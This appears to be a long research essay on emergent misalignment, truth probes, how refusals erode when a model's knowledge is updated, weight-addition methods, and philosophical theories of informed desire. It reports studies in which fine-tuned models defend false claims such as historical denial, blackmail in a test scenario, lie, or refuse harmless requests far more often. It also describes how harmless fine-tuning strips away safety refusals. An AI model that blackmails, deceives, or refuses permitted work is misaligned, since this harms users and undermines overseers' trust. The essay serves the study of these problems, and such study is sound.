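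The behavioural results are less specific. The misaligned models also defended false claims about neutral matters at high rates, and the categories they defended most were not reliably the ones with the largest lifts. Part of the effect is therefore a general tendency to defend any false claim already in the conversation. Llama defended ordinary true claims less often, at 35%, so a tendency to defend any claim, true or false, doesn't explain the whole effect.

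### Rotated probes and equal training budgets

Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false, which would make a probe trained beforehand misleading. In Llama, the truth directions before and after misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means identical. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. They also scored the misaligned model with the original probe, and the lift for historical denial rose from 0.29 to 0.48, so the result doesn't depend on retraining the probe.

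Open character training did less well on this check. With the original probe, its layer-56 result fell from 0.20 to 0.04. When the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the average true and false scores for the trained model, the result rose to 0.39. The effect was positive each time, but its size is uncertain. Removing the direction that separates claims the character would accept from claims it would reject left 61% of the effect.

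The misaligned models were also trained on more examples than the character models. When both kinds were trained on 4,000 examples each, Llama's lift was 0.18 after bad medical advice and −0.03 after answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace. Qwen 3 8B's lifts were 0.03 and 0.07, so it did not show this difference, but its misaligned version still defended false claims four times as often.

### Training a model on answers it believes are false

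Villegas-Suarez and colleagues began with questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then make them more wrong in three rounds of rewriting. Another model rated the results, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. An answer at the lowest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

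They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately, then asked it unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four domains, misalignment was greater when the original model had assigned the training answers a lower probability. The correlations were above 0.8 on questions from Betley and colleagues and above 0.7 on a set from the UK's AI Security Institute. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their general ability, with some losses after training on trivia and cooking.

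The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still preferred the true answer in multiple-choice questions. With a truth probe, the kind of wrong answers the models were trained to give became harder to distinguish from true ones. The researchers call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

These data can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of content, though. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea is harder to believe, but it is also more like something a troll would write. On the persona account, training a model on a troll's answers could misalign it regardless of what the model believed.

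Another experiment dealt with this by keeping the false claim the same and changing how the model learned it. The researchers started with 20 facts from recent events and general knowledge, and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true. This step matters because, as *Did you lie?* (2026) points out, models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to contradict.

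One false claim was that Remain won the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership by 52% to 48%. The researchers had a model answer questions about it under two sets of instructions:

- In the instructed version, the model had to answer incorrectly on the basis of the false claim and never admit that it was false.
- In the immersive version, the instructions described a world in which Remain had won and told the model that it knew this to be true.

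The researchers deleted the instructions before fine-tuning, so the model was trained only on questions and answers. Any effect of the framing had to come through the wording and details of the answers.

To measure how much of the original belief survived, they compared probe scores for true and false statements about each fact:

$$B = \frac{\text{mean score of true statements}-\text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

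If the means are 1.2 and 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, then $B = 1.6$, and the model still represents the true version as truer. A negative $B$ means that the model now represents the false version as truer.

The instructed version caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on the questions from Betley and colleagues. On the second set of questions, it caused more for 11 facts and tied on the other, a fact about mitochondria. After immersive training, $B$ was below zero for most facts. Among the models with instructed training, those that kept more of the true belief were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on the first set and 0.77 on the second.

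Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. Belief also can't fully explain the effect of framing, because immersive models were less misaligned than instructed ones at the same $B$.

Neither dataset looked harmful. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.25% of the answers about any fact, compared with 76% of a bad-medical-advice dataset. The researchers checked general ability for two of the facts, and MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. Instruction-following fell five to eight points further after instructed training than after training on the true version.

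### Evidence against a simple rule

Other experiments suggest that contradicting a model's beliefs is not enough to misalign it. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B guess bloggers' gender and trained it on its own wrong guesses. Training on right guesses had almost the same effect on later honesty tests. They then chose 34 persuasive wrong answers. For these, a probe could recover the true gender from the model's activations 74% of the time. Training on them made the model's answers about Chinese censorship somewhat less honest but did not change its results on a test of lying under pressure.

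The two studies may be compatible. A guess about a blogger's gender is a much weaker belief than one about where the Eiffel Tower is, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would also predict little misalignment in that case. Their results are harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o than obviously wrong advice did. Subtle errors may suggest an author who wants to deceive, while absurd ones may look like jokes. If so, misalignment depends on the character the answers imply as well as on how false they are.

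Wording could also contribute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The instructed and immersive answers differed enough in style that a simple classifier could usually tell them apart using only function words such as "the" and "of".

### What caused what?

Sturgeon and colleagues chose which training each model received, so their comparison shows that training on bad medical advice shifts a model's representation of truth. It does not show that the change in values caused the shift, because bad medical advice is full of false claims, and learning them could have disturbed that representation directly.

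The test with insecure code is useful because the code contains no claims about history. Training Qwen 2.5 14B on it moved historical denial claims 0.23 towards true, even though only 1.3% of the model's answers were misaligned. But claims in favour of AI dominating humans moved 0.36 towards false, which doesn't fit a simple change to a more villainous outlook. A better test of whether values affect what a model represents as true would be to add Nadaf's persona subspace to a model that had received no harmful training, then read the truth probe.

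In *Knowingly Wrong*, the researchers controlled the framing, so the experiment shows that how a model learns a false claim affects how misaligned it becomes. They measured, but did not control, how much of the old belief survived training, so its link to misalignment is a correlation that differences between the facts could produce. The two framings differed most on Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and hardly at all on some news events. Denying something that every schoolchild learns may leave more of the old belief in place and also make the text's author seem stranger.

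Researchers could test this by first implanting the false claim about the referendum with synthetic documents, then training the model on the instructed answers. If it became less misaligned than a model that still held the true belief, belief would be part of the cause.

### Are the probes measuring belief?

These findings depend on truth probes, which might respond to tone, the current persona or what the model is willing to assert rather than to truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on Llama 3.3 70B. One of their probes was trained on plain true and false statements outside a chat, much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used. They compared it with a new probe also trained on questions where the instructions demanded a false answer. A probe scores 1 if it always ranks true answers above false ones, 0.5 if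 it performs at chance, and 0 if it always ranks false answers above true ones.

| Test | Plain-statement probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| True and false answers, both under a false-believing persona's prompt | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| The false answer is more likely | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The persona privately holds the false belief | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| The true answer breaks a formatting instruction | 0.07 | 1.00 |

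In one example from the last test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The plain-statement probe tends to rank "[11]", which is wrong but in the right brackets, as truer than "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong ones, so it responds strongly to whether an answer follows instructions. The probe in *Knowingly Wrong* follows a different earlier method, but von Klinski and colleagues found the same weakness in a probe built with that method.

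This makes it hard to treat a single probe score as evidence of belief. However, Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's turn, where they were not answers to any instruction. If their probe mainly tracked what the persona would say, it should also have moved a lot after character fine-tuning, but it hardly did. A separate probe predicted with 95% accuracy which falsehoods a character would accept, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. In *Knowingly Wrong*, every instructed model asserted its false claim, yet the amount of surviving belief varied widely, so that probe was not just tracking assertion.

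Tone is a more plausible explanation for the misaligned models, because many of the test statements were shocking. But in Llama, scores for statements endorsing violence rose by only 0.03 and those for statements endorsing crime by 0.07, far less than scores for historical denial. Negating each statement would be a further check, because it reverses the statement's truth while barely changing its subject or tone. *Social Priors* (2026) applied this check to versions of Qwen3-32B trained on conflicting accounts of the world, and the scores reversed as expected in all 12 testable cases.

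General truth directions detect falsehoods across many domains, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they change a model's behaviour less effectively than domain-specific ones. In the character models, claims with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, though the correlation was only 0.21. The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories.

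The persona explanation is the hardest to rule out. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted "factuality" directions in Gemma 3 27B that still worked when the model was told to give opposite answers. But these directions reversed during some role-played conversations. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, its representation of the answer switched back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play rather than a change in belief.

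Nobody had prompted the misaligned models to play a part, so role-play within a single conversation can't explain their shift. They could still have learned to play a character across conversations, including that character's view of history. *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish such a lasting role from belief.

A claim that a model makes only as part of a role might change when the model is given a different character, while a belief might persist. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents stating that Qwen3 believed a certain false claim. The model acted on the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. Researchers could give a misaligned model several names and characters, then check whether its answers and probe scores about the Holocaust change.

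## Updating a deployed model's knowledge while keeping its post-training

Suppose a developer has an assistant whose conduct is acceptable and wants it to know about events since its training ended. There are three main ways to do this:

- Put documents about the events in the prompt and leave the weights alone.
- Continue training the assistant on new text.
- Train a new base model that knows about the events, then add the weight changes that post-training made to the old one.

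If the model has a memory table, the developer could also confine the edits to that.

### Documents in the prompt

Prompting is the easiest method to undo, because deleting the documents restores the original model exactly. But the documents can change the model's behavior while they are in the prompt, as the facts about Hitler did.

The model may also not use the facts in its prompt. When Sutradhar and Roger put 80 false facts in the prompts of an unmodified Qwen3-8B, it acted on them in only 30% of its responses, and it usually cited the prompt as its source. A developer adding true facts should do better, since some of the false ones were absurd. For an election result, the developer would probably want the model to cite the prompt.

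The size of an update is a bigger problem. Unlike an election result, a year of medical research doesn't fit in a prompt, so the model has to search for the relevant part. The tests with invented people showed that models search less well when they know little about the subject.

### Continued training and the loss of refusals

Training the assistant on new text removes the need to search, but even harmless text can weaken its refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews experiments in which refusals of adversarial prompts dropped sharply within five steps of fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports weaker refusals in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school maths, sentiment labels or code. It treats the problem as a kind of forgetting and adapts continual-learning methods to reduce it.

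Fine-tuning may damage safety training because a few examples pull the weights directly against it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on 100 harmless examples. Choosing the 100 that conflicted least with the safety training did less damage than choosing at random, but more than 52% of harmful requests still succeeded. Conflict therefore explains part of the damage, and general drift in the weights seems to be enough to cause the rest.

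The style of refusal a model originally learned also affects how well its safety training survives later updates. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) taught models different styles of refusal, then trained them on 10,000 harmless instructions. Stock refusals faded fastest, while refusals that analysed why a request was harmful lasted best.

Most of this evidence comes from instructions and answers, but an update would consist largely of documents, which can also affect how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about the behaviour of AI systems can affect a model's alignment even when it appears only in the last 1% of base-model training. That experiment used 500 million tokens of such text, far more than a typical update would contain, and added them before post-training. Still, a year of news now includes many reports of AI misbehaviour, so a developer should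 check what the new text implies about AI as well as whether it is accurate.

Self-distillation may limit the damage. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a model with a demonstration in its prompt to teach the same model without the demonstration. The student learns from its own attempts, which should keep it closer to its usual behaviour. But *Denser ≠ Better* reports that dense self-distillation can cause larger changes in both weights and responses, and warns against using it by default to stabilise a model.

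### Adding the old post-training to a new base model

Developers usually add specialist knowledge before post-training, in a stage that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* calls mid-training. Doing this for every update would mean repeating the post-training each time. Weight addition reuses the old post-training instead:

$$W_{\text{updated}} = W_{\text{new}} + (W_{\text{assistant}} - W_{\text{old}})$$

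Adding the old post-training to the new base model gives $W_{\text{new}} + (W_{\text{assistant}} - W_{\text{old}})$, where $W_{\text{old}}$ is the old base model, $W_{\text{assistant}}$ is the assistant made from it, and $W_{\text{new}}$ is the new base model. This equals $W_{\text{assistant}} + (W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}})$, which adds the new knowledge to the finished assistant. *Logit Grafting* applies a similar idea to a model's output scores.

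A toy model has three weights. The first pushes the model towards naming the new election winner if it is positive and the previous winner if it is negative. The second sets how strongly the model refuses when neuron 1 is active, and the third does the same for neuron 2. In the old base model, neuron 1 is active for dangerous requests and neuron 2 for recipes.

| Weight | Old base | Assistant | Difference | New base | Sum |
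|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the new winner | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Refuses if neuron 1 is active | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Refuses if neuron 2 is active | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The updated model names the new winner and still refuses dangerous requests. But if post-training had repeatedly trained the assistant on the old result, lowering the first weight by 5 instead of 0.2, the sum for that weight would be −2 and the updated model would name the previous winner.

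A new base model trained from scratch would cause a worse problem. Its neuron 1 might respond to recipes and its neuron 2 to dangerous requests. It would work just as well as a model with the original order, but after the addition it would refuse recipes and answer dangerous requests. The method therefore needs two base models whose parts still do the same jobs, which is most likely when one was made by training the other further. They also need the same architecture, or the subtraction isn't defined. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigns the weights before the transfer to try to relax the first requirement, and suggests removing or repeating layers when the models have different numbers of layers.

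Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested how far apart the base models can be for the transfer to work. They fine-tuned five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B on the same maths data and added the resulting weight differences to the other checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. Adding the difference from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier instead gave 77.1%. Adding the difference from either of the two earliest checkpoints lowered the score to under 20%.

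Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between linearly connected models. Two models are linearly connected if a model still works at every point on the straight line between their weights.

### What the transferred difference carries

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) first made the method known in *Chat Vector*. They trained the base version of LLaMA-2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat and base models. For comparison, they also trained the chat model on Chinese text. On prompts likely to draw out toxic language, the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 with weight addition, 0.11 with continued training and 0.16 for the Chinese base model. This was an early sign that addition preserves some safeguards better than continued training does, although avoiding toxic language is only a small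 part of a model's values.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues used the method to add Llama 3.0's post-training to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. This raised the base model's instruction-following score from 36.4% to 83.3%, compared with 80.5% for the official Llama 3.1 assistant. On competition maths, however, the combined model scored only 29.9%, while the official assistant scored 50.3%, so a developer who reuses old post-training misses any later improvements to it.

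Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the closest experiment to an ordinary knowledge update in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They trained Llama 3.1 base models on a document about a subject new to the models, then added the usual post-training. Accuracy on 60 questions about the document rose from zero to 76.7%. Instruction following improved slightly, but the 8B model's score for using software tools fell from 67.9% to 56.5%. None of their benchmarks measured refusals or values.

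The difference also transfers habits that a developer may not want. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on text about Hong Kong and added Qwen's post-training. In the paper's maths example, the 8B model reached the right answer but reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as the original assistant had. The 8B model beat that assistant on a Hong Kong benchmark. The 30B model did slightly worse than its counterpart and had trouble ending about 4% of its answers on an English exam.

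### Tests that include values

Few tests of weight addition measure both values and instruction following. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest so far in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained base models on synthetic documents, added the resulting weight changes to the corresponding post-trained assistants, and compared the results with assistants trained directly on the documents.

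One of their measures is how decisive a model's preferences are. Nutter and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to choose between two of 500 items and estimated $P(x \succ y)$, the probability that it prefers $x$ to $y$. Decisiveness is the average of

$$|2P(x \succ y) - 1|$$

over all pairs. A model that prefers one item 90% of the time scores 0.8 on that pair, and one that chooses at random scores 0. They tested Qwen3-14B with five false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics:

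| Training | Belief in the claims | General ability | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Assistant trained on the documents | 92.8 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Same, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Base trained, then weights added | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

The third row compares the methods at about the same level of belief, because a weaker update could look safer just by changing less. Weight addition still did much less damage than direct training. Its advantage was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. In a single run of each method, documents promoting animal welfare lowered that model's decisiveness from 67.7 to 63.4 with weight addition and to 56.8 with direct training.

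Decisiveness shows whether a model has stable preferences, but not whether they are the same as before. A model that went from consistently preferring honesty to consistently preferring flattery could still score high on decisiveness.

The timing of the training matters too. Nutter and colleagues trained updates at different stages of OLMo-3-32B and added each to the finished assistant. Only the update trained before instruction tuning left the assistant's preferences as decisive as before. But training can also happen too early. *Graft organisms*, a model card for related experiments, reports that an update trained at the end of OLMo-3-7B's first pre-training stage had essentially no effect on the finished assistant. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

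Weight addition only approximates real retraining, and Nutter and colleagues measured how closely. They trained all the weights of Qwen3-14B on the animal-welfare documents before post-training, after it, or separately, adding the weight changes afterward. They trained the control on ordinary text instead.

| Measure | Control | Documents before post-training | Documents after post-training | Weight addition |
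|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths correct | 81.8% | 91.8% | 2.5% | 64.5% |
| Instructions followed | 45.3% | 49.0% | 36.8% | 44.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.0% | 7.4% | 47.0% | 31.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 82.2% | 82.0% | 96.8% | 94.2% |

Weight addition left instruction following almost unchanged, but the model refused about six times as many harmless requests as the control. A developer who tested only instruction following would miss this. Continued training on documents also made refusals more common, while training on harmless instructions and answers made them less common, so a developer can't assume that an update will raise or lower refusals.

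The collapse in the maths score after direct training depended on the settings. At a fifth of the learning rate, the model scored 87%, but the documents changed its behaviour less. The post-training in this experiment was also much lighter than a company would use.

In another experiment, the documents described a constitution, a written statement of how an AI should behave. Nutter and colleagues took versions of Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron Super that another group had trained and tested them in a scenario with an opportunity for blackmail. The instruction-tuned control blackmailed someone in 37% of runs, compared with 31.5% for the model trained on the constitution before instruction tuning and 1.2% for the model made by weight addition. Ordinary post-training had removed most of the documents' effect, whereas weight addition avoided this loss by adding the full effect afterwards.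 This helps if the documents teach good conduct, but addition might also preserve an unwanted slant in a collection of news articles.

Scores on the other value tests changed less. Those for handling conflicts between values stayed within about a point of the control's. The rate of lying was 14.7% for the model trained first on the constitution, 21.3% for the control and 22.7% for the sum, but these differences are uncertain because the test had only 75 questions. The documents were meant to change the model's values, so the experiment doesn't show how an ordinary factual update would affect those values.

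Testing an update at normal strength can also miss a disposition it carries. Training Qwen3-14B directly on bad medical advice made 15.0% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the same conversations and added the resulting weight changes to Qwen3-14B, the rate was 0.13%. Tripling those changes raised it to 15.8%.

### When new information reverses a choice

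A rise in refusals looks like a change in values, but new information can have the same effect. Suppose people ask an assistant how to unlock second-hand phones. Helping an owner is worth 10 points, helping a thief costs 90, and refusing is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the person is a thief, $B$ the benefit of helping an owner and $H$ the harm of helping a thief, the expected utility of helping is

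$$EU(\text{help}) = (1-p)B - pH$$

At first, the assistant estimates $p$ at 5%. Helping is worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 90 = 5$, so it helps. Then an update adds reports of widespread phone theft, and the assistant's estimate of $p$ rises to 20%. Helping is now worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 90 = -10$, so it refuses, although it values every outcome the same as before.

A change in values could produce the same refusal:

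| Case | Chance of a thief | Harm of helping a thief | Expected utility of helping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% | 90 | 5 | Help |
| New information | 20% | 90 | −10 | Refuse |
| New values | 5% | 300 | −5.5 | Refuse |

Conversely, if an update raised $p$ while post-training faded and lowered $H$, the assistant might go on helping as before, and its unchanged behavior would hide the change in its values.

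### Separating new information from new values

The two explanations predict different switching points. The assistant should help whenever $p$ is below

$$p^* = \frac{B}{B+H}$$

With the original values, $p^*$ is $10/100$, or 10%. New information about thefts changes the assistant's estimate of $p$ but leaves $p^*$ alone. Raising the harm to 300 lowers $p^*$ to $10/310$, about 3%. A developer could look for this difference as follows:

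1. State the probability in the prompt, vary it from 1% to 30%, and find where the old and updated assistants switch from helping to refusing.
2. Give the old assistant the new documents in its prompt and check whether it now makes the same choices as the updated one.
3. Repeat the first step with requests on subjects that the update didn't cover.
4. Run the same tests on a control assistant, updated in the same way with ordinary text that leaves out the new facts.

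If both assistants switch near 10%, and the old one starts refusing after reading about the thefts, new information explains the change. If the updated assistant switches near 3%, even on unrelated subjects, its values have probably changed. If the control also switches near 3%, the updating method, rather than the new facts, caused the change.

The prompts have to state the consequences as well as the probabilities, because $H$ depends partly on facts. An assistant that learns thieves use stolen phones to empty bank accounts will expect more harm from helping a thief, even if it cares no more about theft than before. The developer should also ask for the assistant's own estimate of $p$. If the prompt gives 5% but the assistant still estimates 20%, its switching point is weak evidence about its values.

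The second step has a similar weakness. An old assistant that ignores the documents provides no useful comparison, and one that uses them may only be going along with the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger note that behaviour alone can't distinguish going along with the prompt from belief. The test can still show that the information is enough to change the assistant's choice, provided the assistant treats the documents as evidence and not as an instruction to refuse.

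Real models also don't maximise expected utility consistently, so the developer would have to ask each question many times, in several wordings, and estimate the probability at which the assistant helps half the time. If an update makes choices nearly random at every probability, there is no switching point to compare. That result would be closer to the loss of decisiveness that Nutter and colleagues measured than to the adoption of new values.

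Two assistants with the same test results may still react differently to the same update. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers ended the pre-training of one copy of a small Pythia model with ordinary web pages and that of another copy with safety material. After instruction tuning, the two were closely matched on refusals, general ability and instruction following. Both then received the same further training, which removed far fewer refusals from the copy trained on safety material.

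## Proposals to give an agent more knowledge and the same values

A developer who adds an election result to an assistant wants to change one belief and leave the assistant's values alone. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed the same thing on a much larger scale. One long-standing theory defines a person's good as what they would want if they knew everything relevant. A later proposal is for a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more. A recent one is to build an AI that learns as much as possible about the world but has no goals.

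### A better-informed adviser

Full-information theories base a person's good on the desires they would have if they were better informed. A simpler theory counts whatever a person wants as good for them, but *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

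In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) draws on Brandt and introduces an adviser. Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His adviser is Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in choosing means to ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so Railton concludes that clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

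Lonnie-Plus has to consider what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position, which may differ from what he wants for himself. For example, he has no use for more information, but he might want Lonnie to have more. Railton therefore changes the adviser's knowledge and reasoning but holds fixed Lonnie's body, tastes, history and circumstances. He wants to allow for people being wrong about their own good while keeping that good connected to what can motivate them. Someone who learns that they wouldn't want something if they knew more about it is usually less inclined to pursue it.

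In this example, new knowledge changes only Lonnie's choice of means, because he wanted to feel better all along. More knowledge might also change what he wants for its own sake. Railton admits that informing a person may "perturb his psychology" and so alter the interests it was supposed to reveal. He suggests that we can often predict how one new belief would change someone's desires, and that a series of such changes might take us to full knowledge. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". Order can matter in language models, where Nutter and colleagues found that the same documents had very different effects before and after post-training.

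David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. It makes sense to repair a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and repairs would be pointless. Enoch argued that consulting informed desires likewise makes sense only if there is a fact about what is good for us that doesn't depend on our desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information shows people what an option is really like. Lonnie wants milk as he imagines it, a drink that will settle his stomach, but the milk he can get won't do that.

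### Knowledge that changes the person judging

Lonnie could learn about dehydration from a book, but some things may be impossible to know without experiencing them, and the experience can change the person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his examples is an adviser who compares all the first kisses someone might have. The adviser needs to know what each would be like, but after experiencing one, can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

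The adviser could perhaps forget each experience before having the next. It would then give a separate verdict from within each life, and we would need another way to choose between conflicting verdicts.

Connie Rosati published a related argument in 1995. Someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's paper, fully appreciating each life takes a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so much that it might have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

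Rosati also argued that a person might not care what such an adviser wants. Suppose someone with little empathy freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and may therefore recommend tact. The person could reply that the advice comes from somebody with different concerns. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them that loves chocolate would want it.

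Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that the arguments apply only to theories that require all information. A more modest theory could appeal to what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being. I think the modest version is enough for many decisions, since Lonnie can choose water over milk without comparing every life he might lead. It helps less with choices such as whether to have children, where the missing experience may matter most.

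Shemmer asks what standard the adviser should use. Suppose the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants the original person to convert too. That person could reasonably refuse. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Zhuang (2025) likewise argues that Railton's account is either circular or doesn't easily explain why the advice should matter to the person.

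A language model can learn an election result without having any experiences, but the way it learns can still change its outlook. This happened when researchers taught a model harmless facts about Hitler by having it answer in the first person.

### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should aim for. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision, but Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't help him, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

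Yudkowsky's AI would similarly predict what all of humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that most people strongly shared and few strongly opposed.

Only the first of these changes adds knowledge, and the third deliberately changes some values. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, and would not count the murder among the things Fred wants. The proposal therefore takes people as they are now, including their wishes about what to become, as its fixed starting point.

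Yudkowsky had two main reasons for this. First, he thought moral views had improved and would improve further. In 2004, many people could still remember when Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and an AI that preserved today's values exactly might preserve similar wrongs. Second, he didn't want programmers to impose their own moral principles on everyone else. If human motivation has 245 parts and the programmers copy only ten, the AI will disregard the other 235.

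Yudkowsky recognised that such ambitious predictions could go wrong. Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would need years of education before he could say how to build one. Yudkowsky expected different possible versions of Fred would probably build different AIs. He therefore wanted the AI making the predictions to measure how unpredictable and self-contradictory a predicted wish was, and how hard it would be to explain to the person today. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, though it might stop us from destroying it. If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

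These limits partly answer the objections about experience, because they let the AI leave a question open when different ways of informing Fred lead to different answers. They don't answer Rosati's worry that Fred might have no reason to care about the wishes of someone who has changed so much.

The AI also has to keep the same goal while it learns and rewrites itself. Yudkowsky listed this as a separate technical problem and considered it relatively straightforward in theory. He was thinking of an AI with a precisely specified goal, but today's language models have no such goal stored separately, and their refusals can weaken after training on harmless text.

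### The same behaviour from different goals

To help Fred, the AI has to know that he wants the diamond and mistakenly thinks it is in box A, not that he wants box A for its own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation.

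They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and error. If $\pi$ is a complete description of the behaviour, a division into planner and reward fits whenever

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Some planner fits any reward function at all, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Every division that fits also has an opposite that fits equally well. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then

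$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Lonnie drinks milk when he feels ill, but drinks water once a doctor has told him that he is dehydrated. At least four divisions fit this behaviour, and they disagree about what a perfectly informed and rational adviser should recommend before he sees the doctor:

| Lonnie's goal | How he chooses | What the adviser recommends |
|---|---|---|
| To recover | Whatever he believes serves his goal best | Water |
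| To stay ill | Whatever he believes serves his goal worst | Milk |
| To do exactly what he does in each situation | Always the most valuable action | Milk |
| None | By fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

In both of the first two rows, Lonnie drinks milk while he believes it will help him recover and switches to water when he learns that it won't. But more knowledge and better reasoning would lead to opposite advice in the two rows.

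A preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second row, even though it looks absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little to that length, and the last two rows need only the behaviour and a few extra instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account would probably be longer because it has to specify each human bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

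Choosing between the rows takes what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as rational. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta R(a)}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

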